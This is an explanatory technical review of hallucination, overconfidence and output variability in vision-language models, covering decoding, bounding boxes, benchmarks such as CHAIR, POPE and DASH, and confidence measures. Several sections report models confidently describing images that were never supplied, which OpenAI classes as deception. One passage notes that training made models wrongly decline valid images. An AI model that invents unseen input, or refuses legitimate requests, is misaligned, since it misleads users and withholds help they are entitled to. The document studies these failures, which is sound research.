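# Overconfident hallucination and output variability in vision-language models: definitions, measures and detection

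## How a vision-language model produces answers, boxes and confidence

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts, read documents and find objects in a scene. Sometimes a VLM describes or locates something that is not in the image, which is called hallucination. Hallucinations are hardest to catch when the model gives them high confidence, because people and programs use confidence to decide which answers to check. Many detection methods therefore ask the model the same question several times and look for disagreement. This works only if wrong answers vary, which depends on how the model produces them.

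We use one hypothetical example throughout. An 800 by 800 pixel photograph shows a canvas bag on a bench. Someone asks a VLM what is on the bench, and the model answers "a pouch".

### From pixels to the next word

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical three-part layout. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small "merger" network compresses those lists, and a large language model writes the reply. *ResVision* (2026) describes how Qwen3.8, a later model in the same family, processes an image. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them together, so that each patch's numbers also reflect its surroundings. The merger then joins each block of two by two patches into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. The bag photograph becomes a grid of 25 by 25, or 625 tokens. Other models fix the number of visual tokens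 in advance. Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 visual tokens.

Detail can disappear in this step. In one photograph in *ResVision*, a shoe has four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes spanned two visual tokens and the model counted three stripes. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes spanned eight tokens and the model counted four, although the enlargement added no information. But a wrong answer does not prove that the encoder lost the evidence. The researchers also placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A linear classifier read the correct count from the visual tokens every time, but the language model always miscounted from the same tokens when there were more shapes than tokens.

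The language model receives the visual tokens along with the text tokens of the question (a text token is a word or a fragment of one). It then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image and all the text so far (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). A decoding rule picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose the vocabulary holds only three words after "a", and the model gives "pouch" a probability of 0.6, "bag" 0.3 and "hat" 0.1. The 0.6 is the model's probability that the sentence continues with "pouch". Testing is needed to show whether it is also a fair estimate of the chance that "pouch" is correct, and often it isn't.

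Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the same photograph and question yield "pouch" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "pouch" appears in about six of ten runs and "bag" in about three. Many systems discard the less probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold (*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

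### Temperature and entropy

How much the sampled answers differ depends on a setting called temperature. Before there are probabilities there are raw scores, one per token, known as logits. Dividing every logit z by the temperature T, exponentiating, and dividing by the total gives the probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) derives an equivalent method that needs only the probabilities at T = 1. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These total 0.46, so "pouch" ends up with 0.36/0.46, or 0.783.

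| Temperature | "pouch" | "bag" | "hat" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.898 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 | 1.038 |

The last column gives the entropy, H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i), which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens are equally likely. For three tokens, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10. Mattei and Loureiro prove that entropy rises with temperature. Temperature does not change the ranking of the tokens, so "pouch" stays ahead of "bag" in every row. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and as it grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely.

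Temperature therefore affects any method that asks a model the same question repeatedly and counts how often the answers agree. At T = 1, the probability that five samples all give "pouch" is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. At T = 0.1, it is 0.995. The photograph and the network are the same in both cases, so unanimous answers at a low temperature are a poor measure of how strongly the photograph supports the answer. Entropy has the same weakness, because it is close to zero at T = 0.1. For this reason, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, generated answers at T = 0.1 and ran a second pass at T = 1 only to measure entropy. Rescaling the stored logits from the first pass would not have been enough, since a different token at any step changes every later distribution. For the same reason, the result about entropy, which holds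 for one choice among fixed options, does not automatically apply to whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common claim that a higher temperature always makes a language model's output more diverse.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers can measure a VLM's confidence in an answer in several ways, none of which is standard. Seifi and colleagues compare several of them. Token confidence uses the probabilities of the words in the answer, here 0.6 for "pouch", or their entropy. Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes when prompted, such as "95%". For self-evaluated confidence, the researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of the token for "true". The three figures can differ widely for the same answer.

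Token confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. A model that splits its probability between "pouch" and "small bag" has higher entropy than one that puts all of it on "pouch", even if both terms describe the same object. Semantic entropy, a measure of output variability, addresses this by grouping answers that mean the same before computing the entropy.

### Boxes written as text

If the user asks where the bag is, the same network writes coordinates. Google Cloud's documentation page for its Gemini models, *Bounding box detection*, gives the format as [y_min, x_min, y_max, x_max]. The coordinates are measured from the top left corner of the image on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the image's size. For the bag, the model might write [400, 300, 800, 700]. In a photograph 800 pixels high, the top edge of the box is then at pixel 320 (400/1000 × 800) and the bottom edge at pixel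 640.

Writing boxes as tokens goes back at least to *Pix2seq* (2021), which treated object detection as language modelling and wrote each object as five tokens, four for the box and one for the class. Current models differ in how they write the coordinates. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Qwen2.5-VL, which writes pixel values digit by digit (1921 becomes 1, 9, 2, 1), with the paper's own model, Rex-Omni, which reserves one token for each value from 0 to 999. Rex-Omni uses four tokens for a box that would take 15 with ordinary tokens and separators.

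Whatever format the coordinates take, the model generates them as tokens, so they have probabilities and depend on the decoding rule and temperature. Google's sample code sets the temperature to 0.5, so a box can move from one run to the next. Models can also report an object's absence as text. For example, *GroundingPI* (2026), a model for locating things on request, writes "None" after a category that the image lacks. The number of boxes depends on when the model stops generating text. Jiang and colleagues attribute duplicate and missing boxes to a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model always continues from a correct beginning, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

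Dedicated object detectors are either closed-set, finding only the classes fixed in training, or open-vocabulary, accepting class names or phrases as text. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-vocabulary detector. It picks the 900 positions in the image whose features best match the text, refines a box at each, and scores every box against the words, all in one pass and without a decoding rule. The user sets a threshold and keeps the boxes that score above it. For a phrase that refers to one object, Grounding DINO returns the box with the highest score. In the bag photograph, a detector given the word "pouch" might keep one box at a threshold of 0.5 and six at 0.1.

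A detector outputs a ranked list of boxes, whereas a VLM writes a finished answer, usually without scores. *WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026) compared both on photographs of waste. Average precision, the standard measure for detectors, grades the ranking of the boxes, so it could not be used for the VLMs' unranked boxes. The study instead judged each VLM on the one set of boxes it had written, and for that comparison cut the open-vocabulary detectors' lists at a score of 0.25. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) shows that detector scores also depend on the size of the object and the wording of the query, so a score should not be read as the probability that a box is right.

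### When is a box right?

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two boxes by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose an annotator has drawn the bag at [400, 200, 800, 600] and the model writes [400, 300, 800, 700], the same box shifted 100 units to the right. Each box is 400 by 400 units, with an area of 160,000. They overlap in a strip 300 wide and 400 high, with an area of 120,000. Together they cover 160,000 + 160,000 − 120,000 = 200,000, so the IoU is 120,000/200,000 = 0.6.

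*Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule that counts a box as an error when its IoU with the annotated box is below 0.5. The model's box passes. If it were shifted by another 100 units, the two boxes would share 80,000 of the 240,000 square units they cover together. The IoU would then be 0.33, and the model's box would fail even though it still covered half the bag.

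IoU can also compare two answers when nobody has annotated the image. Google Cloud publishes code for two versions of Gemini alongside example answers to the same request, which is to find the socks with a face in a photograph. The two boxes for one sock are [234, 649, 650, 863] and [238, 627, 649, 863], with an IoU of 0.90. The two boxes for the other sock are [6, 246, 386, 526] and [24, 24, 521, 526], with an IoU of only 0.40. Both answers describe the second sock as a light blue sock with a cat's face in the top left of the picture, so comparing only the labels would miss the difference.

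### Ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong

An error score is a number meant to be higher when an answer is more likely to be wrong. The simplest is 1 minus the token confidence, so "pouch" has an error score of 0.4. Suppose the model answers five questions about the photograph.

| Question | Answer | Right? | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is under the bench? | dog | yes | 0.1 |
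| What colour is the door? | red | yes | 0.2 |
| What is on the bench? | pouch | no | 0.4 |
| What is the bench made of? | wood | yes | 0.5 |
| How many windows are there? | three | no | 0.7 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Two wrong and three right answers make six pairs. "Three" scores above all three right answers, and "pouch" scores above "dog" and "red" but below "wood", so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. Calibration error separately measures whether answers given with a confidence of 0.6 are right 60% of the time.

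In selective prediction, the system answers a question only when the error score is below a threshold and passes the others to a person or a stronger model. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. At a threshold of 0.3, the system answers two of the five questions, both correctly, so coverage is 40% and risk is zero. At 0.45, it also gives the wrong answer "pouch", and the risk rises to one in three. If the risk may not exceed 20%, the limit that Seifi and colleagues use, the system can cover at most 40% of the questions, whereas a perfect ranking by error score would allow 60%.

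If the model instead gave "pouch" a probability of 0.95, the answer's error score would fall to 0.05. With everything else unchanged, the model would make the same number of mistakes, but "pouch" would rank as the safest of the five answers. The AUROC would drop to 0.5 (three of six pairs ranked correctly), which is chance. Any threshold that admits an answer would admit "pouch", and the risk would never fall below 25%, so a system with a 20% risk limit could not answer at all.

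The answer "a pouch" raises three questions: whether the image supports it, how confident the model is in it (and by which definition of confidence), and whether the model would give it again for the same photograph or a slightly altered one. Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, under greedy decoding the model repeats "pouch" every time for the same photograph, whether the probability of that answer is 0.6 or 0.95.

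## What counts as a hallucination when there is an image

Researchers use "hallucination" for at least four things: content that does not match the image, false statements about the world, wrong answers of any kind, and answers to questions the model should have declined. An answer such as "a pouch" may count as a hallucination under one definition but not another. Published rates also depend on the definition used. The same answers from one OpenAI model give a hallucination rate of 40% or 89%, depending on the denominator.

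### Four definitions

Most definitions of hallucination in VLMs start from the image. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or does not support. This rule is strict for long answers, because one such claim is enough. The image descriptions in the paper's benchmark contain 4.2 claims on average. If each claim in a four-claim description had a 10% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, 34% of such descriptions would count as hallucinated.

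*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) adds established knowledge as a standard. It calls a mismatch with the image a faithfulness hallucination, and a mismatch with world knowledge, such as taking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, a factuality hallucination. The two standards can conflict. If a photographed poster reads "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a model that transcribes it accurately will repeat a falsehood, while a model that corrects "Sydney" to "Canberra" will misreport the poster.

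Tests with an answer key often treat every wrong answer as a hallucination, since the key cannot show why the model went wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict*, describe hallucinations more narrowly, as prediction errors that conflict with common sense, logic or the laws of the physical world. That restriction is hard to apply. Calling a canvas bag a pouch breaks no law of physics, but it fits the same paper's broader definition of visual hallucination as any discrepancy between what the image shows and what the text states.

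The fourth definition concerns what a model does when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question. The clearest example is AA-Omniscience, a text-only test from the firm Artificial Analysis. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, the test has 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, which also include partly wrong answers and abstentions.

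Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The hallucination rate is the share of questions to which a model gave a wrong answer, out of those it did not answer correctly. A model that knew 99% of the answers and guessed wrongly on the rest would therefore have a rate of 100%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time. GPT-5.5 thus gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, which is 37% of the whole test.

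OpenAI uses the same term with a different denominator. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini had an accuracy of 22% and a hallucination rate of 26% on SimpleQA, a text test of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that this model abstained on 52% of the questions. The three figures add up to 100%, so the hallucination rate must be the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. The table applies both formulas to OpenAI's figures. For the two larger models, the abstention rate is 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers.

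| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 40% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |

The two small models have similar accuracy, but o4-mini almost never declines to answer, which accuracy alone does not show. In the last column, gpt-5-thinking looks nearly three times as bad as gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it answers more than twice as many questions correctly. A hallucination rate based on abstention should therefore be reported alongside accuracy.

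### Objects, attributes, relations and scenes

Researchers also sort hallucinations by what the model gets wrong. In the photograph of the bag on the bench, mentioning a hat that is not there would be an object hallucination, calling the canvas bag leather would be an attribute hallucination, and saying that the bag is under the bench would be a relation hallucination. If the bench is in a park and the model describes a railway station, that is a scene hallucination.

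Papers divide the types differently. Chen and colleagues put relations, events and settings under "scene-level", whereas Yang and colleagues treat relations and events as separate types and have no scene type. Chen and colleagues also count the number and location of objects as object-level, so a misplaced box is an object error while a wrong "under the bench" is a scene error, even if both come from the same misjudgement. Rates for "object hallucination" from two papers may therefore cover different mistakes.

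The types are still useful, because models can do well on one and badly on another. Huang and colleagues built a set of questions that separates perceiving an image from reasoning about it. Reasoning about relations exposed the most weaknesses, with hallucination rates of 49.4% for LLaVA-v1.5, 50.4% for mPLUG-Owl2 and 19.9% for mPLUG-Owl3. All three models are old by now, and the drop from mPLUG-Owl2 to mPLUG-Owl3 shows how quickly such figures go out of date.

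### Hard cases

The table applies three of the definitions to six possible answers about the bag photograph. It leaves out factuality because none of the six answers contradicts general knowledge, so a definition based only on world knowledge would not count any of them as a hallucination.

| Case | Does the content conflict with the image or lack support in it? | Would an answer key mark it wrong? | Should the model have declined? |
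|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph is blurred and could show a bag or a pouch. The model answers "a pouch". | Unclear | Depends on the key | Perhaps |
| The bag has four buttons. The model counts three. | Yes | Yes | Only if the buttons are too small to count |
| The caption does not mention the bag. | No | Depends on the task | No |
| The bag is on the bench. The model places it under the bench. | Yes | Yes | No |
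| There is no cat. Asked for the colour of the cat's collar, the model answers "red". | Yes | Yes | Yes, or it should have corrected the question |
| Nobody supplied the photograph. Asked what is on the bench, the model answers "a bag". | Yes | No, if the key says "bag" | Yes |

Ambiguous images are hard for people too. Yang and colleagues had three trained annotators review every sample and kept only those on which all three agreed, which removed about 24.3% of the samples. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the benchmark provides little evidence about borderline images, on which a sensible model might give different answers when asked again.

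A definition of hallucination for use in testing has to go by the output, because the text of an answer does not reveal what caused an error. In *ResVision*, a model that counted three stripes instead of four got the count right on an enlarged photograph. One could call the original error misperception and reserve "hallucination" for things the model makes up. That distinction has some merit, since a larger image helps with misread details and probably not with invented ones. But a user who sees only the answer "three stripes" cannot tell which kind of error it is.

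Omissions are different, because a caption that leaves out the bag makes no claim about it. But if a model answers "no" when asked whether there is a bag, it makes a claim that the image contradicts. Many object tests ignore this error. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) restricts its main study to false "yes" answers and leaves false "no" answers largely to existing detection benchmarks.

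The question about the cat's collar assumes that there is a cat. Naming any colour implies that the cat exists, so the answer "red" contains an unsupported claim even though it does not mention a cat. The same applies to a box that a model draws when asked to locate the cat. Huang and colleagues list a benchmark for absent objects, NOPE (Negative Object Presence Evaluation). Its questions call for answers such as "none" or "nobody", so a model that answers as if the object were present gets them wrong.

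### Questions about an image that nobody supplied

OpenAI tested this case by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The system card lists this test under deception, which OpenAI defines as a mismatch between what the model tells the user and what it reasoned or did. In the same chapter, OpenAI also writes that earlier models would "hallucinate answers" when an image was unavailable. The answer alone shows that the content has no support, but calling it deception requires evidence about the model's reasoning.

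OpenAI had specifically trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with important content missing, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. The test with removed images resembles that training, so the 9% may not carry over to other kinds of missing input. The improvement did not come from a general habit of admitting ignorance, since on SimpleQA the model abstained on only about 5% of the questions and answered 40% wrongly.

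OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking initially appeared to invent answers about missing images more often than earlier models, partly because some prompts had strict format requirements, such as an instruction to output only an integer. A model that follows such an instruction cannot also say that the image is missing. A program that accepts only a number or a bounding box from a VLM creates the same conflict.

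For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models without any image. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if the model described visual details without expressing doubt or stating an assumption. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions that are common in model testing raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The GPT-5 result is compatible with OpenAI's 9%, because Asadi and colleagues asked different questions and included versions with little or no reasoning.

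Their other experiments show that defining a hallucination as a wrong answer is not enough, because an answer can be correct and still have no basis in an image. They tested four leading models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Although this model had no access to the X-rays, it outscored both the leading VLMs and radiologists on a held-out test.

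A definition of hallucination based on support also covers what Asadi and colleagues call a mirage, in which a model invents the input itself and may then answer correctly. When there is no image, nothing supports a claim about its contents, even if the claim matches the answer key. Asadi and colleagues conclude that mirages are not hallucinations, which they describe as false details added to a real task. Their separate term is still useful because it names a failure that accuracy scores cannot detect.

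It is harder to tell whether a model ignored an image it received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels a model's answer as mirage-like or not by comparing the answer given with the image, M(x, q), to the answer given without it, M(∅, q). The label is only a proxy for whether the model ignored the image. A model might answer "dog" with the photograph because it recognised the dog, and give the same answer without the photograph because dogs often lie under benches.

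Why would a model trained on images learn to do without them? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the habit to the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a question Q, an image V and an answer A, they compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image:

loss without image − loss with image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

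Here H is entropy, and I is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to "Which animal is under the bench?" is "dog" in nine out of ten training photographs and "cat" in the tenth, and the photograph always shows which. Ignoring the image then raises the loss by only 0.325 (the entropy of a 90/10 split), compared with 0.693 if dogs and cats were equally common. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the question makes the answer predictable. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never corrects how the model responds to them.

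To fix this, the researchers added such cases to the training. They paired each training question in turn with its proper image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trained the model to decline to answer in the last three cases. This followed a first training stage that contrasts right and wrong images. They tried the method on ten base models in 15 training runs. Before training, the models gave mirage answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions with invalid images, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. The black images no longer caused any mirages, and most of the remaining errors came from wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

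The training also made the model wrongly decline to answer for some valid images, and their share varied from 3.5% to 25% across four runs of a single model. A user who measured only unsupported answers would see an improvement in all four runs and miss these refusals.

### Counting absent objects in captions

The oldest widely used measure for captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues proposed in 2018. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, give its two formulas:

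CHAIR-i = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-s = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

Suppose a model captions a photograph "A dog sits under a bench with a handbag on it, beside a bird and a bicycle", and everything is there except the bicycle. One of the five objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIR-i is 1/5, or 20%. CHAIR-s is 100%, because the only caption contains an absent object. If the model captions a second photograph "A dog under a bench", and both objects are there, CHAIR-i across both captions falls to 1/7 (14%) and CHAIR-s to 50%.

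The program finds objects by comparing the caption's words with a fixed list. For photographs from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday scenes, the list has 80 categories. A table of synonyms maps "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" to "dog", so that a dog still counts as present if the annotator wrote "puppy". As a result, a model can call a poodle a chihuahua without penalty. It can also invent a lighthouse without penalty, because lighthouses are not among the 80 categories. CHAIR does not check colours or positions. It also does not penalise omissions, so the model in the example could bring both scores down to zero by mentioning only the dog and the bench.

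Dai and colleagues applied CHAIR to the captioning models of 2022. About 10% of the captions for COCO photographs mentioned at least one absent object, a share known as CHAIR-s. A common extra training step, which rewarded similarity to human captions, increased this share for one model, VinVL Base. Its similarity score rose from 129.3 to 140.4, but its CHAIR-s also rose, from 10.0% to 10.9%. On photographs of less familiar objects, the same step raised CHAIR-s from 21.2% to 32.1%. A caption can evidently score higher by matching more of the expected words even when one of them names an absent object. Captions mentioned fewer absent objects when the image encoder used smaller patches. Halving the patch width from 32 to 16 pixels lowered CHAIR-s from 17.9% to 14.7% in models of about the same size.

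Current models write longer descriptions about many more things, so newer measures check claims instead of words from a list. In the *OmniHallu* system, GPT-4.1 splits a description into single claims. An open-vocabulary detector, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, checks the claims about objects, and three VLMs vote on attributes, relations and events. GPT-5.2 then uses these results to judge each claim. On image descriptions, this procedure agreed with the human labels for 82.6% of the claims, compared with 76.2% for GPT-4.1 alone. Claim checking covers far more than CHAIR does, but a judge that disagrees with the human labels on about one claim in six cannot reliably measure a hallucination rate of a few percent.

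### Yes-or-no questions and wrong labels

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from 2023, avoids the problem of finding objects in free text by using yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in three ways. The random setting draws them by chance, so the bag photograph might come with a question about a giraffe. The popular setting uses objects that are common across the collection, such as chairs. The adversarial setting uses objects that often appear with those in the photograph, such as a frisbee when the photograph shows a dog. A model that answers from association rather than from the image should do worst in the adversarial setting.

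A model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right, as does one that always answers "no". The true negative rate, which is the share of questions about absent objects that the model correctly answers "no", is therefore more informative than overall accuracy. Augustin and colleagues tested three newer VLMs on POPE and found an average true negative rate of 96.0%. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish the models, and errors in the labels begin to matter.

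POPE takes its labels from COCO, whose annotators did not mark every object. Augustin and colleagues looked at 137 cases in which the VLM PaliGemma answered "yes" and the label was "no". In 25.5% of them, the object was in the picture, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. Only about half of the supposed hallucinations were clear errors by the model.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 40 of 1,000 questions about objects labelled absent, and the labels are as unreliable as in PaliGemma's case. About 10 of the 40 objects are actually present and 9 are unclear, which leaves 21 hallucinations and lowers the rate from 4% to about 2%. Wrong labels can also raise a model's score, because a model that overlooks an unlabelled object gets credit for answering "no". Label errors therefore affect models' scores by different amounts and can penalise the model that recognises objects better. When Neuhaus and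 Hein later relabelled the POPE images as RePOPE (2025), the ranking of the models changed noticeably.

### Searching for images that cause false "yes" answers

POPE scores are also easy to read too broadly, because the benchmark covers only 80 kinds of object in one collection of photographs. DASH instead searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for groups of similar pictures in which a given VLM reports a given object that is absent.

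The search for, say, a leopard begins with a language model. It writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a VLM think of a leopard without containing one. One version of DASH uses these texts directly as search queries. The other, DASH-OPT, turns each text into an artificial picture and adjusts the input of the image generator to minimise the sum of two terms:

−log p(VLM answers "yes") − log(1 − p(detector finds the object))

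The first term is small when the VLM assigns high confidence to a leopard being in the image. The second is small when a separate object detector gives a low score for a leopard, and this term stops the generator from drawing one. The resulting image then serves as the query.

For each query, DASH retrieves 20 real images and keeps those for which the VLM answers "yes" and the detector finds nothing. It then fetches 50 similar images for each remaining image and applies the same two tests. This second round distinguishes errors that recur across similar images from an error on a single odd photograph. Finally, DASH clusters similar images.

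Augustin and colleagues ran the search for 380 kinds of object on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They found more than 19,000 clusters, containing about 950,000 images. Some clusters are easy to understand, such as the pictures of bare mountainsides in which PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird. Others are less obvious. PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads, and one LLaVA-NeXT model reported a dam in cartoons of frogs and pictures of bare feet.

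An object counted as absent if the detector didn't find it, so the detector's mistakes could have made correct answers look like hallucinations. The researchers checked ten PaliGemma images for each object by hand. The object was present in 5.2% of them and 7.8% were ambiguous, far less than in the disputed POPE cases. They also rephrased the question in 11 ways. The two LLaVA-NeXT models still answered "yes" about 80% of the time. PaliGemma averaged 72%, but only 31% for a wording close to one used in its training. Most of these wrong answers therefore persist when the question is reworded, which is a problem for any method that looks for disagreement between rephrased questions.

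Many of the images fooled other models too, but the rate varied widely. On average, 60% of the images found for other models fooled one VLM with a CLIP image encoder, compared with 11% for Llama 3.2. The size of the language model made little difference, with rates of 19% for Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters and 18% for the 72-billion version.

DASH-B is a smaller benchmark built from images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 wrongly reported an object. It contains 1,341 images in which two people confirmed that the object was absent, and as many in which it was present. The researchers then tested four models that had not been used to select the images.

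| Model | Accuracy on DASH-B | Correct "no" answers on DASH-B | Correct "no" answers on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 68.9% | 40.9% | 97.3% |
| Ovis2 (8B) | 71.4% | 44.8% | 94.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.1% | 60.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 76.7% | 92.7% (valid replies only) |

PaliGemma 2 has the best result on POPE and the worst on DASH-B. Neither figure measures how often it hallucinates in ordinary use, because POPE underestimates the problem for objects and scenes outside COCO, and DASH-B consists entirely of absent-object images chosen because they had misled other models. DASH does show, however, that the errors cluster. A user whose photographs resemble one of the clusters could repeatedly get the same false "yes" from a model with an excellent POPE score.

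Training on such images helps somewhat. Fine-tuning the original PaliGemma on DASH images that were not in DASH-B raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0%. Its accuracy on POPE fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.4%, so anyone who looked only at POPE would have concluded that the training did harm.

### The definition used from here on

From here on, a hallucination is output content that the image contradicts or does not support. This includes what the answer assumes about the image as well as what it states, so naming the colour of a cat's collar counts if the image contains no cat. A confident description of a missing image also counts, even if it happens to be accurate, as does misreading a detail or giving the wrong position for an object, whatever the cause. Omissions do not count, and neither do mistakes about the world that involve no claim about what the image shows.

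The definition also leaves out confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) describes hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. That description fits the most troublesome cases, but it excludes low-confidence hallucinations, so we could not ask how often they occur. If a model gives "a pouch" a probability of 0.3 and the photograph plainly shows a bag, the answer is as unsupported as it would be at 0.95, although it would be an overconfident hallucination only at 0.95.

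## What overconfidence means and how it is measured

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are right. Judging this takes many answers. Suppose a model answers "a pouch" with 95% confidence and the photograph shows a bag. That error alone is little evidence of overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, would be wrong on about 50 of every 1,000 answers it gave at 95%. Any hallucinations among those 50 would still be overconfident hallucinations, since that term only requires high confidence in a single unsupported answer.

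### Three readings of confidence

Token confidence, verbalised confidence and the model's judgement of its own answer need different access to the model.

The simplest measure of token confidence for an answer of several tokens is the sequence probability, which Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, define as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If a model writes "a small canvas pouch" in four tokens at 0.9 each, the sequence probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The mean token probability does not fall just because an answer is longer, but it can hide one doubtful word. It is 0.9 in this example, and would still be 0.9 if the first three tokens had a probability of 1 and "pouch" had 0.6. In multiple-choice tests, the answer is a single letter, and researchers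 divide its probability by the total probability of all the answer letters. All these measures require token probabilities, which anyone can compute for a model with public weights but which companies do not always release for their own models.

Verbalised confidence requires only text, so it works with any model that states its confidence when asked. A typical prompt, from *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), is "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." Some models do not comply. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked the small model SmolVLM for a number and got a usable one in only one of five trial attempts. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* leaves out answers that lack a usable number, whereas Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, assign them a confidence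 of 50%. The same answers can therefore yield different calibration results.

Self-evaluated confidence usually goes by the name P(true). Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022, according to *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026). To compute it, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* takes the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False" at the first token:

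P(true) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

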